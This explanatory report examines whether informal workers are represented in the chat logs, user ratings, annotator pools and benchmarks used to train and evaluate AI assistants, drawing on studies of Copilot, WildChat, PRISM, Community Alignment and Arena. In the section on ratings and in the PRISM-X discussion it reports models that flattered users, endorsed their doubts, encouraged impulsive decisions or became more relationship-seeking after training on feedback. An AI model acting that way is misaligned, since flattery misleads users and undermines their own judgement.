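Users' names give limited evidence of who appears in the logs. Globally, people with typically feminine names now account for more than half of ChatGPT use, but OpenAI lists Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali as the countries where people with typically masculine names account for the largest share. Domestic workers in these countries are probably especially scarce in the logs, because most of them are women.

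### Light and heavy users

People who do use an assistant can still have little influence on what a developer learns from its logs. Suppose nine light users have two conversations each and one heavy user has 60. The light users want long answers 30% of the time and the heavy user 80% of the time. The average across people is 35%, but the average across conversations is 68%, because the heavy user supplies 60 of the 78 conversations. In general,

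$$\text{average over conversations} = \text{average over people} + \frac{\text{Cov}(n, p)}{\bar{n}}$$

where *n* is a person's number of conversations, *p* is how often that person wants a long answer, and *n̄* is the mean number of conversations. The two averages differ whenever heavy users want something different from light users. A developer can remove this error by giving each person equal weight, at the cost of relying on light users' few and noisy records.

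Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) show that heavy and light users differ. They studied people who began using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Since the logs didn't mark first conversations, they treated people as new if they hadn't appeared in the previous three months. Most people use the assistant on only a few days, so a simple random sample would contain few heavy users. The researchers instead drew about 250 people who were active on one day, about 250 on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days. The sample contained 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations.

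Light users were people active on 1 to 10 days, and heavy users were those active on 26 or more. Heavy users wrote longer sentences, sent more messages per conversation and had more conversations per day. They also asked more about programming and writing and less about travel and shopping.

An AI classifier judged that heavy users completed more of their tasks than light users did, by 19 percentage points for summaries, 15 for translation and only 4 for looking up facts. This is weak evidence that the assistant serves light users worse. Two human judges agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked. In a check of the public logs described below, many tasks marked incomplete came from people who had no clear task, such as someone who only typed "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a measure of how concrete a request is.

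The study included only people who used Copilot's English-language interface. It didn't record their jobs, so its light users could include both a lawyer who prefers another assistant and a trader with an expensive data plan. The study gives good evidence that heavy users are a poor substitute for light ones, but much weaker evidence about what informal workers want.

### Whether light users become heavy users

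Hicke and Tomlinson found little sign that light users gradually come to behave like heavy users, so developers probably can't wait for the difference to disappear. People who would become heavy users already behaved differently from light users in their early conversations. Over a user's whole history, message complexity rose by only 6% to 10% and task completion by at most 2%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes.

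Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did. Over the six months, simple factual queries fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, while research and writing became more common, mainly because new users had different habits from earlier ones. If informal workers join an assistant late, their arrival may likewise change the logs even if existing users keep the same habits. Copilot's newcomers moved overall behaviour towards that of heavy users, so late arrivals aren't necessarily more casual users.

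OpenAI reports more change among ChatGPT users. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks tried is cumulative, so it can't fall even if someone returns to a single task. Hicke and Tomlinson instead counted the kinds of task and topic in each quarter of a user's active days, and found that the number fell by roughly 10% to 30%. The two results are compatible if people try various things at first and then settle on a few they do often.

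### The public logs look more like heavy use

Researchers outside the companies often rely on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. They could use it through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Other researchers have used these conversations to train models and to build tests of them. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the topics with those in the Copilot data:

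| Share of conversations | Light Copilot users | Heavy Copilot users | Light WildChat users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's light users talked about programming more than Copilot's heavy users did. WildChat was also closer overall to Copilot's heavy users than to its light ones, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This was true both for topics (0.19 from heavy users and 0.28 from light ones) and for the kinds of task people wanted done (0.26 and 0.34).

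Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it describes public datasets as skewed towards casual use. The two statements probably compare public data with different products. Copilot was attached to a search engine and handled many quick queries, whereas Strauss notes that 46% of use on Claude's consumer site is work-related. Use in WildChat could therefore be heavier than on Copilot but more casual than on Claude.

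Individual users are also hard to identify in WildChat. It has no accounts, so Hicke and Tomlinson treated each internet address as one user. This counts a person who moves between networks as several users, and people who share an address as one. To limit the second problem, they removed addresses with more than 161 conversations or with more than three countries, states or languages. This removed only 3,099 addresses but about a fifth of the conversations. Mobile operators often put many customers behind a single address, so this filter may remove people who go online only by phone, along with the automated traffic.

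### Donated histories from four countries

Researchers can also ask people for their own logs. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who exported and shared their complete ChatGPT histories. These contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The median user had 60 conversations, and a quarter had 15 or fewer.

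Roy Chowdhury and Garimella first sorted the conversations with OpenAI's own categories, and the results looked similar to OpenAI's global figures. They then had software group similar conversations within each country, without any fixed list of topics. This revealed several local uses that the global categories had hidden:

- **Pakistan:** translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic, with 7.2% of conversations.
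- **Nigeria:** current affairs was the second-largest topic, with 7.0%.
- **India:** health and wellness came first with 8.0%, and earning money online made up 5.7%.
- **Brazil:** health and wellness also came first, with 9.2%, and self-reflection and emotions made up 5.5%.

Religious questions were a prominent topic only in Nigeria and Pakistan. In its public data, OpenAI groups translation with fiction and editing under "Writing", and how-to advice with tutoring and health under "Practical Guidance". A question about how to price tomatoes before they spoil would probably fall under "Practical Guidance", so a developer who looked only at these broad categories wouldn't notice if thousands of market traders began asking it.

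In every country, 55% to 64% of conversations were about personal matters. Work made up 18.5% of conversations in India, compared with 27% in OpenAI's earlier global figures, although many of the Indian participants were students.

People's habits also changed more than in the Copilot study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared users' first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of users. But in a check against human labels, only 35% of the conversations that the classifier put in this category belonged there, so the true share is probably lower. Most of the conversations in this category that one researcher read also contained a practical request. For instance, someone might describe their symptoms and worries, then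 ask what a medicine does.

People often have expressive conversations with ChatGPT in a language other than the one most used for ChatGPT in their country. In India, 89% of conversations that asked ChatGPT to perform a task were in English, compared with 69% of expressive ones. Most of that difference came from the topics people discussed. Still, a developer who trained only on English logs would miss a larger share of expressive conversations than of writing and coding tasks.

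The study is unusual because it probably includes many informal workers. The researchers recruited through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks, usually without an employment contract or social insurance. But these workers are literate, comfortable online and mostly proficient in English, and they leave a lot of data, so they can't represent informal workers who leave little, such as people who sell vegetables or clean houses. Their work also affects the results, since people who earn money online are likely to ask how to earn more.

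Recruiting in this way leaves out anyone who doesn't use ChatGPT, including people who reach AI only through WhatsApp, a search engine or Google's Gemini. It also misses people who ask a relative to type for them, unless the relative donates a history, in which case the study records the relative's age and gender instead of theirs. The researchers didn't balance the sample by education or between cities and villages, and they warn that differences between countries may partly reflect who signed up in each.

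### Reaching people who aren't online

A survey can include people who leave no logs, but only if interviewers can reach them. Garimella also runs Rutgers University's *Generative AI Adoption Tracker* (2026), which asks working-age adults in India whether they use generative AI, at work or elsewhere. Its online respondents, also recruited through Clickworker, were more urban and better educated than the population. The project therefore interviewed about 600 people face to face in rural Uttar Pradesh, about a third of its 1,795 respondents.

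The researchers then weighted the answers to match India's population by age, gender and urban or rural residence. They still describe their estimates of AI use as upper bounds, because people who join online panels are probably more likely than others of the same age and gender to use AI. The weights don't account for education or type of work, so an online respondent with a degree may represent a construction labourer of the same age.

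The rural interviews also took place only once, and the tracker's figures over time come only from the online rounds. If AI use spread quickly among villagers who aren't on Clickworker, those figures would not show it.

In-person interviews don't capture poorer people's views if the survey excludes their households. For Google's *75% of Indians desire a daily growth collaborator*, interviewers spoke in person with more than 8,000 people aged 18 to 44 in 18 Indian cities, but only in households in classes A and B, the top of the scale that Indian market researchers use. The report calls these respondents simply "Indians", although the survey left out every village and most low-income families.

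### Who leaves ratings

Far fewer people rate answers than use an assistant. Users of one Google coding assistant rated about 0.6% of turns, where a turn is one request and its answer. If every user rated 0.6% of their turns, someone with 10 turns would have a 6% chance of leaving at least one rating, someone with 100 turns would have a 45% chance, and someone with 1,000 would almost certainly leave one. Ratings would come mostly from heavy users even if light users were just as willing to rate. These users were programmers, and people who use chatbots for other purposes may rate more or less often.

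People also choose which answers to rate. In *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), Anthropic examined conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could undermine a person's own judgement became more common over time, but Anthropic cautioned that the increase might reflect changes in who gives feedback and what they choose to rate. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than others, so approval doesn't always mean that an answer served the user well.

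In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that several changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

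This is evidence that ratings can push a model in a consistent direction even when it has an enormous number of users, but it doesn't show that the people who rated were unusual. Users who left no ratings might have liked the flattery just as much, and then ratings from everyone would have produced the same problem. The episode therefore supports caution about ratings in general more than any particular claim about informal workers.

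### How a model can learn from silence

Since few people rate answers, developers can also use implicit feedback, such as whether someone copies an answer. A copied answer probably helped, but people may also find an answer helpful without copying it.

Saito and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction for this problem in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*. They designed it for recommender systems, where a person may not click on an item because they never saw it. The same calculation can be applied to a chatbot's silent users:

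1. Record *Y* = 1 if the user copied the answer and *Y* = 0 if not.
2. Estimate θ, the probability that a user copies an answer that helped.
3. Divide each recorded signal by θ. If users copy one in twenty helpful answers, each copied answer counts as 20 helpful ones.
4. Subtract the extra 19 from the unhelpful answers, so that the total number of answers stays the same.

In training, the loss for each answer becomes

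$$\frac{Y}{\theta}\,\ell_{1} + \left(1-\frac{Y}{\theta}\right)\ell_{0}$$

where ℓ₁ is the loss if the answer really helped and ℓ₀ the loss if it didn't. If a share γ of answers helped, users copy a share θγ of all answers, so the average of *Y*/θ is γ. The average loss is then γℓ₁ + (1 − γ)ℓ₀, exactly what the developer would get by knowing which answers helped.

For example, suppose 90% of answers go to office workers and 10% to traders, and 60% of the answers in each group are helpful. Office workers copy half of their helpful answers. Traders copy only 5% of theirs, because they use a phone and have nowhere to paste the text.

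| | Office workers | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that really helped | 60% | 60% |
| Answers copied | 30% | 3% |
| Estimate if silence means failure | 30% | 3% |
| Estimate with each group's own θ | 60% | 60% |
| Estimate with one average θ for everyone | 66% | 7% |

The correction works perfectly if the developer knows each group's θ. If the developer uses a single average θ instead, the estimated share of helpful answers is slightly too high for office workers and still close to zero for traders. A model trained on those estimates would learn to avoid the kinds of answer that traders receive, even though these help as often as any others.

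The logs alone can't reveal θ, the share of answers that helped, because they show only the product of θ and γ, the share of helpful answers that traders copied. If traders copied 3% of answers, perhaps 60% helped and traders copied 5% of those. It's equally possible that 10% helped and traders copied 30% of those.

When θ is small, the estimate is very uncertain even if θ is correct. With 1,000 answers per group, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for office workers and 11 for traders. Developers often set a minimum for θ to limit the large weights that small values produce. A minimum of 10% would make the traders' estimate more stable, but would also lower it from 60% to 30%.

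The correction also fails if θ depends on the kind of answer. Adwoa, the tomato seller, can remember a two-line rule of thumb but might copy a page-long plan to read later. If the developer uses the same θ for both, the long plan will look more helpful than it is.

For people who never signal, θ is zero and the method would divide by zero. These people can easily go unnoticed inside a larger group. Suppose 5% of traders copy every answer that helps them and the other 95% never copy anything. If 90% of answers help the traders who copy but only 58% help the rest, about 60% of answers help overall. The developer sees that 4.5% of answers are copied. If it knows that 5% of traders copy and therefore sets θ at 5%, it estimates that 90% of answers help, which is true only for the traders who copy. The group's true θ is about 7.5%, because the traders who copy receive more than their share of the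 helpful answers. But the developer can't calculate that figure without knowing how often answers help the silent traders.

To find that out, the developer could ask a random sample of users directly after a conversation, for example by voice for those who prefer not to type. If the developer knew which group each user belonged to, the answers would also give an estimate of θ for each group. The developer would learn nothing more about users who ignored the question, and someone would have to contact them outside the app.

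## Who is asked: annotator pools and preference surveys

A developer could pay market traders or domestic workers to compare a model's answers, but companies rarely publish whom they recruited for their leading models. Most of the evidence about who is asked therefore comes from datasets that researchers have released.

### Who supplied the public preference data

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. An influential Anthropic dataset from 2022 had only 115 annotators, and 28 of them did most of the work. For *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026),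 language models wrote the preference data from people's answers to social surveys, without any raters.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research | A data-labelling vendor | Face-to-face interviews for existing values surveys |
| Pay | £9 an hour | $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education | No raters to pay |
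| Traits used for balancing | Age, gender and ethnicity in the UK and US; gender elsewhere where possible | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 people | Sex, age and education |
| Education | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Work | Employment status, but not informality | No occupation or informality in the published breakdown | Not used to choose respondents |

All PRISM participants spoke English, and 84% had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies outside the UK and US so that countries with many Prolific members wouldn't dominate the sample. It still leans towards White, Western and educated people.

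For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked the vendor for annotators who resembled each country's generative AI users rather than its whole population. Even a perfect match would therefore have left out informal workers who don't use AI. The vendor also screened for some knowledge of English, because the instructions were in English and annotators had to explain their choices in English for quality checks. Many annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

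Education was the hardest trait to balance. In India, about 82% of annotators had completed post-secondary education, and 15% had gone no further than secondary school. The figures for Brazil were 74% and 17%. The Indian annotators in this dataset therefore poorly represent India's informal workers.

PLURAL probably comes closest to including ordinary informal workers. Its source, the Integrated Values Survey, has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, and Agarwal and colleagues drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. In a country where 88% of workers are informal, the sample would include about 53 informal workers if 60 of the 100 respondents had jobs.

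But these respondents answered questions such as how important family, work and leisure are to them. Language models then invented situations in which such a person might ask for advice, and wrote one answer the person would supposedly prefer and one they would supposedly reject. A trader's statement that work is very important to her doesn't show how she would want a question about tomato prices answered.

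Agarwal and colleagues checked how much of the survey's information this step preserved. A classifier could identify a respondent's country, out of five, from the original survey answers 89% of the time and from the generated data 78% of the time. The step therefore largely preserved national differences, but the respondents never saw the answers written for them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would agree with all of them. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the parts of 530 real PRISM participants. The simulated participants roughly reproduced the overall ranking of four models, but they predicted individual judgements poorly and were much more alike than the real people.

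For $8 an hour, 176 Prolific members in India, Brazil and Japan compared answers from models trained on PLURAL with answers from other models. They found the PLURAL models' answers more typical of their country's values. Prolific had too few members in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to repeat the test there. An automatic test covered both countries, but it compared models with a survey of middle managers, so a model could improve its score for Zimbabwe by becoming more like Zimbabwean managers.

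### Answers that raters never see

Recruiting the right people achieves little if the answers they compare are all alike. To measure this problem, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey through the polling company YouGov, with 3,000 adults in each of their five countries. Each sample matched the national population by age, gender, education and region. Respondents saw 20 everyday requests, such as how to get better at public speaking, and chose among four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had selected the other three to express two opposing values and a position in between.

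The researchers scored people's choices, and 21 models' answers to the same requests, on two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. In English, nearly all the models gave secular answers that favoured self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. Economic security may matter more to people without sick pay or a pension, but this is a guess because the survey didn't identify informal workers.

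The 41% figure overstates the mismatch somewhat, because it excludes cases where people chose the default Llama answer. They chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, whereas random choice would give 25%. Many people evidently like the usual style of answer. The two countries with the most informal work also had the lowest figures, but five countries are too few to show why.

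Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the answers lack variety. They took the questions from PRISM and had an AI judge always pick the most traditional answer, as if every rater held traditional values. They then trained a small Llama model on these choices and compared it with the untrained version. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained version gave the more traditional answer only 56% of the time, so even a pool made up entirely of people with traditional values would have had little effect on the model. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers expressing diverse values, and training on those raised the figure to 81%.

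Changing which answers are offered can change which one wins a Borda count, but here the answer some people want isn't offered at all. Practical preferences can go unrecorded in the same way. PRISM's models were told to stay within 50 words, so raters couldn't choose between a two-line rule of thumb and a page-long plan. Asking for "diverse values" might not produce that choice either. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe the answer they wanted if none of the options suited them. A spoken version of that question might work for people who rarely write.

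### Whose opinions reward models favour

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) audited seven public reward models. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a survey question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with how different groups of people had answered. Agreement ranges from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

In Elle's tests, the match depended more on the reward model than on the group it was compared with. For PRISM's participants as a whole, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the model. A developer might therefore improve the match for every group by choosing a different reward model. But the order of the groups was fairly stable across models. On questions from US opinion surveys, the correlation between the models' rankings of groups averaged 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.42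 for education levels.

The reward models best matched Americans from the South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well, ahead of some religious groups and people with strong political views. This suggests that reward models aren't always a bad match for poorer people.

The method may partly explain the result, though. If a reward model scores "yes" and "no" about equally, its percentages will be close to 50/50, which matches an evenly split group almost perfectly but gives a group that says "yes" 90% of the time a score of only about 0.6. Groups with mixed opinions would therefore rank well even if the model had learned nothing about them. The questions also concerned public issues in the United States, so they give little indication of whose practical advice a reward model prefers, and the answers of low-income Americans are weak evidence about the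 preferences of, for example, a street vendor in Ghana.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found in *The Ghost Annotator* that four small models from Meta and Alibaba matched young men from sub-Saharan Africa least when labelling offensive or hateful comments. The researchers built a profile of each model from the cases in which its label differed from every human label, then measured which annotators had the most similar profiles. If a model matched all groups equally, about 25% of each group would be among the closest quarter of annotators. The share was about 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the lowest of ten groups, compared with 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

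That result held for all four models when their profiles came from three other collections of comments. When the profiles came from the comments these annotators had labelled, the young men's share ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model. The gap between 22% and 25% is about six of the 169 men and could plausibly be due to chance. Repeating the comparison with more models adds little evidence, because the annotators are the same each time.

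Young African men were the largest group in the pool, and Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more people from a group isn't enough to make models match it. But they tested ready-made models, which had probably not trained on these annotators' labels. If so, the number of young African men in the pool could not have affected the match. The study gives a reason to examine this group more closely, but it provides little evidence about whether better recruitment would help.

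### Are preferences mostly shared?

If most people want the same things from an assistant, a skewed annotator pool does little harm. The best evidence for this view comes from PRISM-X, for which Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back after two years. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, earned £12 an hour for talking to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which:

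- The first was the standard model.
- The second received a written description of the participant, such as their age, gender and employment status, or a summary of their earlier ratings.
- The third had trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
- The fourth had trained on the same ratings but had also learned a separate profile for each participant.

Participants preferred both trained versions to the other two, but the individual profiles added only a marginal gain over training on everyone's ratings together. PRISM's original survey also suggests that people share some preferences. Participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little disagreement. They disagreed much more about how important it is for an AI to reflect their own values, which they rated at 54 on average.

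However, the people who judged the models in PRISM-X came from the same pool that supplied the training data. The result suggests that one model can serve the members of a varied online pool almost as well as individual profiles can, but it does not show that people outside the pool want the same things. Researchers could test this directly by training a model on ratings from office workers and having traders judge it.

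The small gain may also reflect a shortage of data. The median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, which may be too few to learn a person's tastes, and the answers they compared were rather similar. Some of the tastes participants shared are also a concern, since training on their ratings made the model wordier, more flattering and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user.

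Knowing which country people come from cannot replace data on individuals. In the YouGov survey, people within each country varied widely, but the overall spread looked much the same in all five countries. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, could usually tell which country a person came from. The findings are compatible because PLURAL's dilemmas come from questions about values on which countries are known to differ, whereas the YouGov respondents saw everyday requests, such as those for travel tips and wedding toasts. For such requests, weighting raters by country may correct very little, and the important differences could be between people in the same city.

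People can also share a preference and still need different answers. Adwoa, the tomato seller in Kumasi, and an annotator in Paris may both want advice that works, but a plan that assumes cold storage would work only for the annotator, who has no reason to mark it down unless someone mentions that Adwoa has no refrigerator. A skewed pool therefore probably does the least harm to qualities anyone can judge, such as clear language, and the most where judging an answer requires knowing how the user lives.

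### Informal workers who apply a client's rules

Many of the people who label data for AI companies are informal workers themselves. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, describes data workers in Africa and Asia who have contracts of less than six months or count as independent contractors, without a right to a minimum wage or social security. Some earn $1.50 to $2 an hour. Like the Clickworker members who donated their ChatGPT histories, data workers aren't typical informal workers, because most are between 20 and 35 and many have degrees.

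The pool of annotators may be widening, as Uber began a trial in September 2025 that lets drivers in 12 Indian cities label data for extra income. GIZ's findings cover all kinds of data work, including image labelling and content moderation, so it's unclear from them how many of the people who compare chatbot answers work informally.

Even when an annotator pool is full of informal workers, its ratings may not reflect what informal workers want. Data workers have to follow the client's specifications, and employers often demand 98% to 99% accuracy from workers, who can lose their jobs if they fall short. When a comparison has no correct answer, accuracy can only mean agreement with the client's standard or with other annotators. Suppose an annotator in Nairobi compares two answers to a question about spoiling tomatoes and prefers the two-line rule of thumb. If the guidelines reward completeness,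 she marks the page-long plan as better, and her record looks the same as that of an office worker who really prefers it.

Guidelines rarely settle every case, so an annotator's own taste may still affect some choices. Suppose guidelines settle 80% of comparisons and annotators' preferences settle the rest. If formal and informal workers differ by 50 percentage points, replacing an entirely formal pool with an entirely informal one would change the overall result by only 10 points.

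How much of annotators' own preferences a model learns depends on what the developer asks them for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares several published projects. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they favoured applicants who agreed with their own labels at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, in the same year, let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't select them for agreement. Annotators for Community Alignment were told to rely solely on their own opinion, but most were graduates. A pool can therefore miss informal workers' preferences either because it includes few such workers or because they aren't asked for their own opinions.

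### Ratings that aren't stable opinions

Even when annotators give their own opinion, they may not have a settled one. One PRISM participant saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" from the user and a greeting from the model, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, yet the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. The two figures probably differ because a few consistent annotators supplied many of the pairs. If so, most annotators' rates are based on very few pairs, and 56% is an imprecise estimate of how unreliable a typical rater is.

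The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had given conflicting scores to the same exchange. They judged that in 57% of these cases the person had no real preference, often because the exchange was trivial, such as a greeting. In another 32%, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

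If such inconsistency were random, it would make different groups look more alike. Suppose 80% of traders and 30% of office workers prefer short answers, but a fifth of all choices are made at random. In the data, 74% of traders' choices and 34% of office workers' choices would favor short answers, so the gap would shrink from 50 points to 40. Some of the apparent agreement between people in preference data could therefore come from ratings that don't reflect any preference.

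Inconsistency can also push results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a second dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. The less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points out of 100 on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Consistent people aren't necessarily right, though, and nobody has shown that a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

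Demographic traits explained little about which raters were inconsistent, so these data give no reason to think that some groups are inherently unreliable. Even a perfectly consistent group can be misunderstood. If office workers take "helpful" to mean informative and traders take it to mean usable today, both may rate consistently while judging different qualities. Asking raters to explain their choices might reveal this difference, but repeating questions wouldn't.

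### What annotators are for

Whether it matters that informal workers are missing from a pool depends partly on what the developer wants from annotators. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of their role. On the extension account, annotators apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. On the evidence account, they supply information, either about facts or about what a population thinks. On the authority account, they have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects. Each account implies a different way of recruiting:

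| Account | Whom to recruit | If informal workers are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | No problem, as long as the annotators reproduce the developer's judgement |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | The data may lack things that only informal workers know |
| Evidence about preferences | A sample that represents the population | The estimate is biased if informal workers want something different |
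| Authority | A random and representative sample | Informal workers lose their say, even if they would have chosen the same answers |

If people mostly share the same preferences, asking only some of them needn't bias the evidence much, but it doesn't give those people the authority to decide for everyone. Similarly, a country wouldn't deny traders the vote on the grounds that they tend to vote like everyone else.

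Coyne argues that developers can't combine the authority account with the extension account. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with its researchers can't also say that the remaining ones speak for the public. For annotators to represent the public, the developer has to recruit them and also accept their decisions, even when it would have decided differently. By that standard, paying informal workers to apply a company's guidelines doesn't give them a say.

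Coyne recommends using different accounts for different questions. A few experienced traders could be more useful than a large representative sample for judging whether a rule for pricing ripe tomatoes works, because that is a factual matter. Judging whether a phrase is offensive in Kumasi requires a sample of the city's residents, since the answer depends on what they think. If users ask whether a city should clear street vendors from its pavements, the authority account seems to fit best, and a representative panel in most African cities would consist largely of informal workers and their families.

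Tone and style are harder to classify. Coyne leaves them mainly to developers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. On that view, a company may decide for itself that its assistant should give long answers. But if the company wants to give users the style they prefer, the evidence account applies to style too.

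## Whose tasks and judgements evaluations contain

A developer that trained its model without input from informal workers could still discover that the model serves them badly, but only by testing it on questions they ask and having them judge the answers. If instead only one in a thousand questions in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) resembles what market traders ask, an update that makes the model fail all of these lowers its score by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the same update raises the score on the other questions by 0.2 points, the developer sees an improvement.

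The choice of judges matters as well, because an office worker might approve a plan that a trader like Adwoa couldn't use.

### Volunteers who choose the questions and vote

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a widely cited ranking of language models. A visitor to its website types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Visitors are unpaid and don't have to register, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The questions and votes therefore come from whoever chooses to take part.

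Many of these people ask about software. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% concerned programming and software development. It concludes that developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) classed 27% of an older set of 18,319 English questions as engineering and technology, 10% as computer science and AI, 6% as business and 3.5% as health.

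The mix of topics in an evaluation can change which model ranks first. If 30% of comparisons are about programming, and model A beats model B in 60% of those and 47% of the rest, A wins 51% overall, even though anyone who never writes code would be better off with B.

An evaluation dominated by some users' tasks can also exaggerate how much the choice of model matters to other people. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, both now long outdated, on 30 questions per topic. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on Python game programming, but only 53% of those on film recommendations.

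Rankings also depend on the style that voters like. Vodrahalli and colleagues had GPT-4o infer the reason behind each vote, and it named thoroughness in 39% of cases and conciseness in 15%. GPT-4 ranked first overall, but when the researchers used only the votes attributed to conciseness, it came third and the older GPT-3.5 came first. The reasons are GPT-4o's guesses, although people who checked a sample selected the inferred reason more than 70% of the time. Someone who wants a two-line rule of thumb might therefore be better served by a model lower in the overall ranking.

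### What is known about the voters

Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers", and 77% of the early conversations were in English. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted 491,867 voters between May 2023 and August 2024, identifying them by internet address. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes analysed.

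*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) noted that nobody had studied the incentives or behaviour of an average user on such platforms. *Search Arena* (2025) reported that a related site for models that search the web had 11,650 users in 136 countries, who wrote in 71 languages. Despite this wide geographic spread, most of the users in a city such as Accra could still be programmers.

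The voters seem fairly careful. When Chiang and colleagues had two experts judge a sample of the same comparisons, the experts agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90%. But the experts were graduate students at Berkeley, so this is little evidence of whether traders would agree.

People also judge AI more strictly as they gain experience with it. Chen and colleagues followed votes on pairs of models that never changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The increase also appeared when they compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones. In 2024, however, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start, so their ranking of the models had not changed.

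This makes it risky to compare groups by their satisfaction scores. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers. If informal workers are newer to assistants than office workers, they might report equal satisfaction with worse answers. Asking both groups to choose between the same two answers would avoid much of this problem.

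### Benchmarks built from public logs

A benchmark drawn from chat logs can contain only what the people in those logs asked. Chiang and colleagues built one by grouping Arena's questions by topic, selecting challenging ones from each group, and having GPT-4 judge the models' answers. Sampling from every topic limits programming's share of the benchmark, but it can't add a topic that no visitor raised. Selecting challenging questions may also remove everyday ones. A question about ripe tomatoes could look easy because every model gives a plausible answer, even if few of the answers would be useful at a market stall.

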